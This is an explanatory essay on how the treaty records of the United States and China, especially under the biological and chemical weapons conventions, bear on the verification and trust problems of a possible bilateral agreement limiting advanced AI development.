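# The treaty records of the United States and China as evidence about an AI agreement

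## What an AI agreement would ask, and where treaty records come in

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence, and for several years researchers and officials in both countries have discussed whether their governments should agree to limit it. Their worries include AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, military accidents, and people losing control of systems more capable than themselves. The two governments have no binding agreement on AI. People who argue over whether one could work often cite each country's record on past international commitments. American opponents of an agreement tend to point to China's conduct inside treaties, and Chinese officials point to the treaties that the United States has left. The cases come from arms control, trade, the South China Sea, commercial hacking and climate policy. Their relevance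 to AI depends a good deal on what an AI agreement would require.

### What a strict agreement would demand

One of the most detailed drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI smarter than people. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, which it defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until developers know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

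The draft limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a chip performs. It bans training above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs the coalition's approval and works under its monitoring, and below 10^22 a developer needs no approval. Scher and colleagues put the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, so no one could lawfully train either of them again from scratch. They chose a cautious limit because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation every year. The draft also restricts research into algorithms because of these yearly improvements.

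A foreign government cannot directly observe the computation used to train an AI model, but it has some chance of finding the chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and their supply chain is concentrated. The coalition would therefore locate existing chips, track new ones as they are produced, and monitor their use. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. To find hidden stocks, governments would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, data on electricity use, whistleblowers, espionage and challenge inspections, in which one party demands access to a site it suspects. Inspectors would at first have standing physical access to the chips, and tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the hardware might later do part of the inspectors' work. These measures are all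 forms of verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. The draft gives special weight to checks that Washington and Beijing would each run independently.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under such an agreement the world would forgo useful AI, industry would lose money, inspections might leak secrets, and the United States would give up its lead. They also concede that the political will for an agreement does not exist.

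The question of good faith comes up quickly because restraint on AI gives each side little it can see in return. A country that lowers a tariff usually gets something visible soon afterward, and can restore the tariff if the other side stops reciprocating. Under a limit on AI, each side gives up products and military uses now. In return it gets the absence of a disaster, which nobody can observe, and the other side's restraint, which it can observe only as well as the inspections allow. Both sides would have to keep giving up those uses every year, through several American presidencies and probably a change of leader in China, while the temptation to cheat stayed large. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and with a gap that narrow, a year of undetected training could put the Chinese company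 ahead.

So each government has to guess whether the other will keep complying. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says trust between states consists of credibility, predictability and reliability. *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?* (Xiao, 2025) finds a "serious trust deficit" between the two countries. On her account, Washington saw China's industrial policy and economic growth as a challenge to American leadership, Beijing saw American export controls as an attempt to hold China back, and the early foreign policy of Donald Trump's second term also made predictability scarce. A treaty record bears most directly on predictability and reliability, because it shows what a state did years later, when keeping a promise had started to become a burden.

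### What the two governments have agreed so far

Current commitments require very little by comparison. American and Chinese officials held a first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Official talks on AI risk then lapsed for about two years. They returned to the agenda with Trump's visit to China of 13–15 May 2026. After the visit, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no details of its scope, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described the aim as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors and expected talks to start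 within four to eight weeks.

The first dialogue came about four months later. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held it in September during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington followed immediately. It produced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, and put the next exchange "by November 2026", according to passages quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

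The public has two written statements, one from each government, in different words. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), described the Chinese one as a single page with little detail. Neither, as reported, defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. On 28 September, three days after the visit ended, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun added that Beijing was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

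It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 8 October a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. A month later, before the trip, Bessent indicated that the two countries would use a dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

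Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and for keeping it under human control. It doesn't mention the dialogue or the incident channel. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. He ranked this among the major achievements of the trip. The evidence for that agreement is Bessent's statement, since the Chinese account refers only generally to human control. By early December, there was no public report of a separate session of the dialogue.

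Lonergan classes the September measures as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them talk in a crisis. They include no enforcement or verification and don't limit what either side can develop. Some Chinese specialists would keep cooperation roughly that limited. In May Xiao called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommended narrow work on shared risks, such as exchanges on how to evaluate models. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote that China would refuse to be "folded passively" into schemes for assessing risks, reviewing technology or judging compliance that Washington had drawn up alone. aisafetychina summarises both views. An inspection regime like the one Scher and colleagues want would have to overcome Cai's objection, though their draft does give Beijing the same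 powers as Washington.

### How a state becomes bound, and how it gets out

Everything the two governments announced in 2026 is a political commitment, meaning a public promise that is not binding under international law. A government that breaks one may damage its reputation or provoke retaliation, but the other government has no legal claim against it.

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. By signing, a government accepts the text and signals that it means to join. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it must then avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it no longer intends to join. The state formally binds itself later, by ratifying the treaty. An American president can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two thirds of the Senate, which some signed treaties never get. In China, the Standing Committee of the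 National People's Congress, the country's legislature, decides whether to ratify. A president who doubts the Senate will consent can instead make an executive agreement, an international agreement that doesn't need the two-thirds vote. It binds the United States toward other countries just as a treaty does. It is quicker to conclude, but fewer people at home have formally approved it.

Most arms control treaties also contain a withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave lawfully, usually after three or six months' notice. These clauses matter for an AI agreement because a state could give six months' notice and leave without violating the treaty, and the other side would have only those six months to restart work it had shut down, possibly years before.

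Breaching a treaty is different from leaving it, but the two can look the same from outside. When one party seriously breaks a treaty, the others may suspend their own performance or take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to bring the offender back into compliance. *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the U.S. Department of State's annual compliance review, describes such a response. In 2023 the United States stopped giving Russia the data, notifications, inspection access and missile telemetry that it owed under New START, the treaty capping the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. Washington called this a lawful answer to Russian violations and stayed within the treaty's central limits. Leaving a treaty also doesn't erase an earlier breach. The Department holds that North Korea was already violating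 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when it announced its withdrawal in 2003. A state that stops performing may be leaving, cheating or responding to another state's cheating, and the parties are likely to disagree about which.

Many public charges of cheating rest on the accuser's own findings, so the accuser's vocabulary matters. The State Department uses "violation" only for conduct that the United States has determined to be contrary to a binding obligation. It uses "compliance concern" when it has reason to believe that a state may have fallen short, but the facts or the law remain uncertain and it has made no determination. For political commitments, the parallel terms are "adherence" and "adherence concern". If Beijing ignored the new incident channel, for example, the Department could call that non-adherence but not a violation. The Department puts some findings in classified annexes.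 It also assesses the United States in the same document as other countries, and for 2024 it found the United States in compliance with all of its arms control obligations.

### Three ways of using the record

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that China favours arms control on AI because "Beijing intends to cheat and use the tools to create differentiated advantage". Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist and founder of semiconductor companies. They argue that American firms would mostly comply with an agreement because American courts and agencies enforce what the United States signs. In China, they say, the Communist Party stands above the law and would make sure that Chinese firms did not comply. They add that China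 is behind in frontier models and in the hardware to run them, and so gains from anything that slows everyone down.

Dodge and Hochberg allege that China has "a consistent history of ignoring or avoiding the regulatory downsides" of trade agreements, and cite an article on the decline of Lucent, an American maker of telecoms equipment. Their arms control cases are Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union, not China. They conclude that the United States should deny China chips and chipmaking tools and move as fast as it can.

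China's government gives nearly the opposite account. In a 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, China's State Council Information Office wrote that "a certain country" had undermined arms control "by withdrawing from relevant international agreements". The office names the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and only the United States has withdrawn from both. In the office's view, these exits "severely undermined strategic mutual trust". The passage does not accuse Washington of violating the treaties while it was a party to them. The office wrote that China has "ratified or signed" more than 20 multilateral arms control treaties and "strictly complies with their obligations". These include the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which China signed in 1996 but had not ratified when the white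 paper came out. The office did not argue that the United States would leave an AI agreement, but readers can easily infer it, and Xiao's remark about scarce predictability comes close to that claim.

Scher and colleagues grant the distrust and try to design around it. In a low-trust environment, they write, "parties must have the means to verify compliance to their satisfaction", and if each side can see the other's chips, the other side's past matters less. Dodge and Hochberg deny that this can be done. "Meaningful verification regimes are almost impossible against an adversary regime", in their words, because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon with no change that an inspector could find. (By the authors' own note, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of the paper in which this argument stands, and they edited it.)

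The two camps disagree about what there is to inspect. Dodge and Hochberg focus on the uses of a finished model, which are hard to see, and add that computing time, model weights and engineering talent are also poorly suited to inspection. Scher and colleagues would monitor the large stocks of hardware that a developer needs to build a model. But they warn that AI speeding up its own development, the spread of hardware and looser supply chains could each rule out robust monitoring if governments wait too long.

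## China and the Biological Weapons Convention

American officials have said since 1993 that China may not be complying with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The convention bans germs and toxins as weapons but allows research on them for medicine and defence. This raises the question of how one government can tell what another is doing with a technology that also has ordinary uses, on which Scher and colleagues disagree with Dodge and Hochberg.

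### What the convention forbids, and who checks

The convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. China joined on 15 November 1984, according to its foreign ministry's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). Under Article I, a party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons and delivery devices designed to use germs or toxins for hostile purposes. Article II requires a party to destroy whatever remains of an earlier weapons programme or turn it to peaceful use.

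The ban on germs and toxins depends on purpose and quantity. A military laboratory may lawfully grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but growing the same culture for a bomb is illegal. Such work is dual-use, meaning it can serve both peaceful and military purposes.

The treaty's drafters left out inspections, largely because the Soviet Union would not admit foreign inspectors and because many governments then thought germs made poor weapons. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where China, Russia and the United States can each veto an investigation. The Soviet Union is the proven case of a secret violation. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* reports that the country ran an "enormous offensive biological weapons program" after ratifying the treaty, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the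 programme in 1992.

In place of inspections, the parties agreed in 1987 to exchange yearly declarations on topics such as disease outbreaks, high-security laboratories and biodefence research. The U.S. Department of State treats this exchange as a political commitment, and no international body checks the contents of the declarations. Just over 110 of the 186 parties filed one in 2024. China has filed every year since 1989, according to both the U.S. and Chinese governments.

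From 1995 the parties negotiated a binding protocol to add verification to the convention, and by the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a compromise text. Governments would have declared their most relevant facilities, received short visits to them, and faced an investigation if another party raised a serious suspicion. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not accept the text and that no redrafting would fix it. He argued that the measures would probably not detect cheating and that visits could expose American biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets. The talks collapsed, and the parties have never concluded a protocol.

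Six weeks later The New York Times revealed three secret American biodefence projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live agents. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment on the open market, to see whether terrorists could do the same, and had grown harmless bacteria there. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had engineered and test the American vaccine against it.

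The US government said all three were defensive and lawful. It had left them out of its yearly declarations, and officials told the newspaper that the need to keep such work secret was a significant reason the government rejected the protocol. Some arms control specialists thought the bomblet violated the treaty, because the treaty's ban on delivery devices has no exception for protective purposes.

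### The American case against China

The State Department assesses that China ran an offensive biological weapons programme from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s. The Washington Times (2022) reported that the 2022 edition of the department's compliance review gave 1987 as the end date. The department believes that China made weapons from ricin, botulinum toxins and the agents of anthrax, cholera, plague and tularemia, and it names two production sites, in Beijing and Lingbao.

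If those dates are right, China kept the programme going for years after joining, in breach of Article I. But the published evidence for those years is thin. The Department places production at the two sites "prior to China signing the BWC in 1972". That date is a mistake. The government in Taiwan signed in 1972, and the People's Republic joined only in 1984, as the same assessment records. No treaty barred Beijing from making whatever the two sites produced before 1972.

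China's declarations have never mentioned the two sites or any offensive programme, and the U.S. Department of State (2023) added that Beijing had not acknowledged such a programme "publicly or in diplomatic channels" either. Omissions from the declarations do not violate the convention, because the declarations are political commitments, although the Washington Times wrote that the convention requires such disclosure. Article II is binding, but the Department claims only that it has seen no evidence that China destroyed or converted what it had, as that article requires.

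The Department's main concern about China's present conduct is toxins, the poisons that living things produce. In 2023 it reported that Chinese military medical institutions had done research to identify, test and characterise "diverse families of potent toxins", and that China had left this work out of its declarations. The Washington Times (2024) pointed to a 2014 article in the *Journal of Applied Biomedicine* that had Chinese state funding and identified three marine toxins as potential biological weapons. An openly published article is weak evidence of a weapons programme, because scientists looking for antidotes also need to know which poisons an enemy might choose.

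Press accounts have sometimes gone further than the Department's findings. In 2025 the Department judged that China "probably is capable of using publicly available" AI tools to advance work with weapons applications, but The Washington Times (2025) reported that China's military "is using artificial intelligence as part of the effort". The Department has not included the COVID-19 pandemic in its case, and wrote in 2023 that it saw no connection between the pandemic's origins and China's compliance with the convention.

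The last part of the case is that China has avoided meetings on the convention. In 2020 Chinese officials postponed a video meeting, citing unspecified technical problems. The Washington Times (2021) reported that this was the first time in four years that Beijing had refused to meet on the subject. The two sides proposed a new date in early 2022, and China cancelled again. At the convention's review conference that December, Chinese diplomats showed interest in strengthening the treaty but held no substantive talks about their own country's research. Article V obliges parties to consult one another about problems, so the cancellations seem at odds with the treaty, but the Department has based its finding only on Articles I and II.

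### What Washington has found, and how the wording moved

The April 2025 edition of the compliance review, which appears to be the latest the United States has published, sets out two concerns about China's compliance. On Article I, the State Department writes that China "previously engaged in activities with potential BW [biological weapons] applications", including toxin research "for potential military purposes", and that this "raises concerns" about compliance. On Article II, it says it lacks "sufficient information to determine whether China has fulfilled" the duty to eliminate the weapons programme that the United States believes it once had. In the same document, the Department states outright that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes and are violating the convention, but it does not say this about China.

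The State Department's wording about China's current research has changed almost every year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, found stronger concern about China, Iran and Russia in the 2020 summary than in the 2019 edition. According to The Washington Times, the Department wrote in 2020 of activities with potential military applications. The 2021 edition dropped "potential" and described China as engaging "in activities with dual-use applications", as quoted in a draft bill from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2021). The newspaper inferred that American agencies had new intelligence, but the removal of one adjective is weak evidence for that. In 2022, the Department wrote that China had "continued" these activities, according to the Heritage Foundation's *China’s Secretive Work in Biotechnology*.

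The 2023 edition used "potential" again, but in a more serious phrase, "biological activities with potential BW applications". The 2024 edition added the "possible development of toxins for military purposes", according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. The 2025 edition changed "possible development" to "research" and "continued" to "previously". The language hardened until 2024 and then eased a little. The word "previously" is odd, because the same assessment describes toxin research at Chinese military institutions during 2024.

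The charge has weakened since 2005. That year the State Department determined that China was violating the convention by keeping "some elements of an offensive BW capability", according to a passage quoted in *China Biological Overview*, from the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. The present finding is only a concern, and the 2025 assessment gives no reason for the change. China may have stopped something, American analysts may have lost confidence in their evidence, or officials may have become more careful about the word "violation".

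Outside analysts cannot settle whether the American allegations are true, and have to take most of the case on trust, because the supporting intelligence is secret. When the State Department raised its concern about military toxin research in 2021, the Arms Control Association's *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines* noted that further information remained classified. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute linked that year's allegations of non-compliance to rising tension among China, Russia and the United States. That tension gives each government a motive to publicise its suspicions, though it does not make the allegations false.

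### China's answer and its own accusations

China denies all these allegations and, according to the Arms Control Association, maintains that it has never had an active biological weapons programme. At the convention's 1991 review conference, Chinese delegates described a policy of "not developing, producing or stockpiling" such weapons. In a 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office wrote that China "always fully and rigorously fulfills" its obligations. When reporters asked about the 2024 finding, Liu Pengyu, the spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, dismissed it as one of America's "false narratives". In these general denials, China doesn't explain what the toxin research was for or why its declarations omit it.

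Beijing's stronger reply is that it wants verification. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China regretted the failure of the protocol talks and has since submitted a paper urging the parties to prepare for new ones. In *The Biological Weapons Convention at 50* (2025), published by the UN's disarmament office, Fujian Li and Yizhe Li of China Foreign Affairs University call a binding multilateral mechanism "the only viable path" to resolving doubts about compliance. They suggest that inspectors could use genetic sequencing to trace a sample to its origin and AI to spot irregular research. President Trump has since moved somewhat closer to this position. In September 2025 he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Such software could search published papers or outbreak data for anomalies,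 but it could not get anyone into a closed military laboratory.

China makes accusations of its own. In October 2021 the Chinese and Russian foreign ministers issued their first joint statement on the convention, which questioned American military biology at home and in laboratories abroad. In March 2022 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, claimed that the Pentagon controlled 336 biological laboratories in 30 countries, including 26 in Ukraine. The same month Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. In November 2022 only China and Russia voted for a Security Council inquiry into the Ukrainian laboratories. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

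The United States says that its support for foreign laboratories helps detect and control disease, and that it has been open about this support. China has published no proof of weapons work in these laboratories. Its case has the same weakness as the American case against China, because both treat secrecy around dual-use research as a sign of weapons.

### How much the suspicion can prove

The public facts about China are consistent with a hidden weapons programme, but also with a defensive programme run by a secretive military that dislikes answering American questions. The American projects of 2001 show how similar the two can look from outside. The United States had worked on a germ bomblet, omitted the work from its declarations, and rejected a protocol that would have allowed visits, all while maintaining that its purpose was defensive. If omissions and refusals proved that China had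 a weapons programme, they would prove the same about the United States.

China's good record of filing declarations doesn't show that it complies with the convention. Russia also files every year, consistently reporting "nothing new to declare", yet the State Department holds that Russia has an active offensive programme. China's support for verification is also weak evidence so far, because Beijing can safely call for inspections as long as it expects Washington to block them. China does accept international inspections of its chemical plants, which makes its support more plausible, but only renewed negotiations on a detailed text would test it. The most damaging charge, if true, is that China has hidden an entire past programme through more than 35 years of declarations. A government that had done so would be a poor partner in any AI agreement that relied on self-reporting, but the published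 evidence doesn't settle whether the charge is true.

The convention's troubles come largely from banning work according to its purpose while giving nobody the right to inspect. An AI agreement that banned only harmful uses, such as designing pathogens or attacking power grids, would have the same trouble. The limits that Scher and colleagues propose on chips and training runs would largely avoid it, because inspectors can count chips without judging anyone's intentions. Their proposed restrictions on research into better algorithms would have problems much more like the convention's. A small team could do some of that research with little equipment, and a government that suspected its rival of doing so might have only intelligence that it could not publish.

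## Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention in both countries

The United States and China both ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on 25 April 1997, four days before it entered into force. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, it gives foreign inspectors access to military sites and privately owned factories. Both governments have hosted these inspectors for almost 30 years, through several changes of leader and considerable mutual hostility. The AI agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would require similar access to data centres.

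### How the inspections work

The convention prohibits developing, making, keeping or using chemical weapons, and requires governments to destroy any weapons and weapons factories they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that the 193 parties comply. It has to monitor companies as well as armies, because some of the chemicals used to make weapons are also used to make products such as pesticides and ink.

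The checks begin with declarations, in which each government reports every year the plants on its territory that handle chemicals on the convention's three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains agents with few peaceful uses, such as nitrogen mustard, Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as the pesticide chloropicrin, and Schedule 2 lies between them. Governments also declare plants that make large amounts of certain unlisted organic chemicals. For American companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* gives a threshold of 200 tonnes a year. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists China and the United States among the 72 parties that filed on time for 2025. Both also met the earlier deadlines for forecasting their 2026 activities.

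Inspectors then visit some of the declared plants. The American Chemical Society calls these routine inspections "cooperative events", in which the team verifies what the government has declared. The inspections reveal little about undeclared plants. Inspectors made 200 industrial visits in 2024, according to the OPCW's annual report (2025). Of these, 137 were to plants making unlisted chemicals, and they took about eight inspector-days each. Visits to Schedule 1 facilities took about 21 inspector-days each.

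The convention lets any party demand a challenge inspection at any facility or location in another party's territory, including undeclared sites, as RUSI's *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point* explains. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The accused state may protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment or logging off computers. But the OPCW's staff, the Secretariat, "cannot initiate any investigation", as the head of the OPCW (2025) told the Executive Council that October.

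No government had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024, 27 years after the convention took effect. The United States hosted a practice one, which the OPCW announced as complete on 1 August 2001, a week after the US government rejected the inspection protocol for biological weapons. In real disputes governments have chosen milder steps, such as the convention's clarification procedure, which the United States and six other countries used in October 2023 to question Russia about chemical attacks on Ukrainian troops. Russia had to respond, and it denied the allegation, according to the FDD (2024), an American think tank.

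American policy partly explains the reluctance to demand challenge inspections. The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) recommends trying diplomacy first in most cases. Demanding an inspection is also risky, because inspectors may arrive too late to find anything, which would give the accused state an OPCW report in its favour. Some lawyers think governments have been too cautious. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded one after the Douma attack of April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes.

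### China as a host

When it joined the convention, China declared that it had once run a small offensive chemical weapons programme and had since dismantled it. It also declared small production facilities, which it has verifiably destroyed, according to NTI's *China Chemical Overview*. China declared no stockpile. The OPCW lists eight states that did, including one that asked to stay anonymous and is widely understood to be South Korea.

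China also has the most declared chemical plants. In 2023 it declared 1,450 plant sites, of which 1,390 were large enough to inspect, or about 28% of the world total, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023). By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections, including 508 at civilian industrial sites, more than any other party, according to its State Council Information Office. The total reached 710 by March 2025, according to the ministry's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025).

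Despite these large totals, inspectors visit few plants in any one year. The convention limits inspections of Schedule 3 plants and plants making unlisted chemicals to a combined 20 a year in any one country. China received 84 industrial inspections between 2018 and April 2023, a period that included the pandemic. At that rate, inspectors would need more than 80 years to visit every eligible plant once. The ministry's claim that every inspection has confirmed China's strict compliance therefore applies only to the sites that inspectors saw.

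Many of the other inspections check Japan's compliance. Before its defeat in 1945, the Japanese army buried or dumped chemical weapons across China, and the convention makes Japan responsible for destroying them. Of the 621 inspections that China had hosted by April 2023, 146 concerned these weapons. Japan missed destruction deadlines in 2007, 2012, 2016 and 2022, and each time the two governments agreed on a new plan and took it to the OPCW's Executive Council. By the end of 2024 Japan had destroyed 118,620 of roughly 153,700 declared items, and work went faster that year than in any earlier year. The current plan runs to 2027. Chinese diplomats warned in November 2026 that Japan might miss that date too, and said that Japan had cut its budget for the work by 22%, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026). China has an obvious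 interest in these inspections, so its cooperation with them is weaker evidence of its good faith than its cooperation with inspections of its own factories.

China has been less willing to let the OPCW's powers grow. It voted against the organisation's budget for five years running from 2018, because the budget paid for a team that identified who had used chemical weapons in Syria. China argued that the convention did not authorise such a team. Its foreign ministry wants industrial inspections to place no added burden on companies and to be better balanced geographically. Since China hosts more inspections than any other country, a better balance would presumably mean fewer inspections there.

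### What Washington suspects

American accusations against China under this treaty have changed more than those about biological weapons. In its compliance report for 2001, the State Department concluded that China had an active offensive research programme, undeclared facilities and possibly a hidden stockpile. By 2005 it lacked enough information to say whether the research programme was still active. In 2010 it could not confirm that China had fully declared its past activities, and cited a spill of nitrogen mustard at a pharmaceutical factory. In 2011 it assessed that China's declaration of its historical programme was accurate, and its March 2012 report listed no compliance issue for China. NTI sets out this sequence without explaining the reversal. Declarations and inspections may have helped to resolve American doubts, or American analysts may have revised weak intelligence. China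 had admitted a past chemical programme and submitted its facilities to inspection, whereas it denies ever having had a biological one.

The Senate's tenth condition for consenting to the convention in 1997 required the president to report every year on which countries were complying. In 2021 the State Department reported for the first time that it could not certify China's compliance, and it repeated this in April 2024. That is weaker than a finding of non-compliance, which the department made in 2024 against Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria. The Washington Times summarised the department's 2025 assessment as saying that China "appears to be violating" the treaty, which is stronger than the 2024 wording.

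The U.S. State Department bases its doubts on research into toxins and pharmaceutical-based agents, which are drugs that could incapacitate or kill people if sprayed. It reports that scientists at a Chinese military institute have expressed interest in military applications of such drugs, including fentanyl, and that other organisations have done military research on animal venoms and marine toxins. In November 2023, American officials raised with China the possible development of fentanyl aerosols. China answered that it does not use fentanyl for law enforcement, which does not explain the military research.

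The two governments also disagree about what the convention permits. In 2021 the OPCW's members decided that spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system was inconsistent with the convention's exception for law enforcement. China opposed the decision, though it says its own police do not use such weapons. In a joint statement with Iran, Russia and Syria, it argued that the convention lets each state choose its own method of law enforcement, provided that the types and quantities of chemicals fit that purpose.

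Routine inspections can't settle the matter, because fentanyl is on none of the Convention's three schedules and a laboratory needs only small amounts for research. Inspectors could enter the military institute under a challenge inspection, but the United States has chosen bilateral talks instead. OPCW staff have been inside at least one Chinese military laboratory, on a technical visit to the Institute of Chemical Defence in June 2019, but that was a facility China had chosen to declare.

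### The late American destruction

The United States had far more to destroy than China, with a declared stockpile of roughly 28,000 tonnes of chemical agent. The Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance* gives the original deadline as 29 April 2007, ten years after the convention took effect, with extensions possible in exceptional circumstances. The OPCW extended the American deadline to 29 April 2012, the latest date the convention allowed, but the United States missed that deadline too.

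The last US weapons were at depots in Colorado and Kentucky. Residents had opposed incinerators, and Congress made the Pentagon look for other methods, which took years to develop and build. Russia and Libya were also going to miss the deadline. In December 2011 the members of the OPCW let all three continue under closer reporting, with completion dates that each set for itself. Only Iran voted against. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017.

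Aftergood (2020) observed in *US Stands By the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the first Trump administration stayed committed to this treaty while it retreated from several others. By then the United States had destroyed more than 90% of its stockpile, and Congress had set a deadline of 31 December 2023 for destroying the rest. The work ended on 7 July 2023, at a total cost of about $42 billion, according to the reference site PolicyRisk. The OPCW verified the destruction, which eliminated the last declared stockpile of any party to the treaty.

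The United States finished destroying its chemical weapons 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. It reported the delay openly, inspectors could follow the remaining weapons, and five successive presidents kept the destruction programme going. Other governments never had to uncover anything, but they did have to accept that a powerful state could miss a binding deadline and negotiate a new one, as Japan has done four times.

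### The exceptions in American law

In October 1998, Congress passed the law that carries out the convention, with two exceptions. The first, set out in the U.S. Code, lets the president deny a request to inspect any American facility if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The second prohibits sending any sample that inspectors collect in the United States to a laboratory outside the country. The Senate had demanded this prohibition in 1997 as a condition of its consent to the convention.

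Title 22 of the U.S. Code sets further limits on inspections. An FBI agent accompanies each inspection team, except at sites where the government is destroying weapons. The government must ask a plant's owner for consent and needs a warrant if the owner does not give it. Inspectors normally see no pricing, patent or research data unless the convention requires access. The law also bans exporting samples, with no such exception.

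These exceptions are domestic law, and the convention allows no reservations to its articles. A president who blocked a challenge inspection would probably put the United States in breach, since a state cannot use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty. There is no public record of a president using this power. Because of the ban on exporting samples, a foreign government that doubted a result would have to rely on an analysis done in the United States. American supporters of the convention objected to both exceptions at the time, partly because other governments could claim the same privileges. The United States would find it awkward to complain if China refused an inspection on security grounds.

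### From chemical plants to data centres

Parts of this system would transfer to AI fairly easily. A government could declare data centres above a certain number of chips, much as it now declares chemical plants above a certain tonnage. There are far fewer large data centres than chemical plants, and chips, unlike chemicals, aren't used up in production. Both countries also have long experience of protecting commercial secrets during foreign inspections of private sites, and neither has left the convention over a leak.

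Sampling has no obvious equivalent for AI. A swab from a reactor can show whether a listed chemical has been there, but a chip keeps no similar trace of last month's calculations. Inspectors would need computing logs or monitoring devices, which could expose customers' data and a developer's methods, the information both governments would most want to protect. An American rule that no log may leave the country would be a natural extension of the existing rule on samples.

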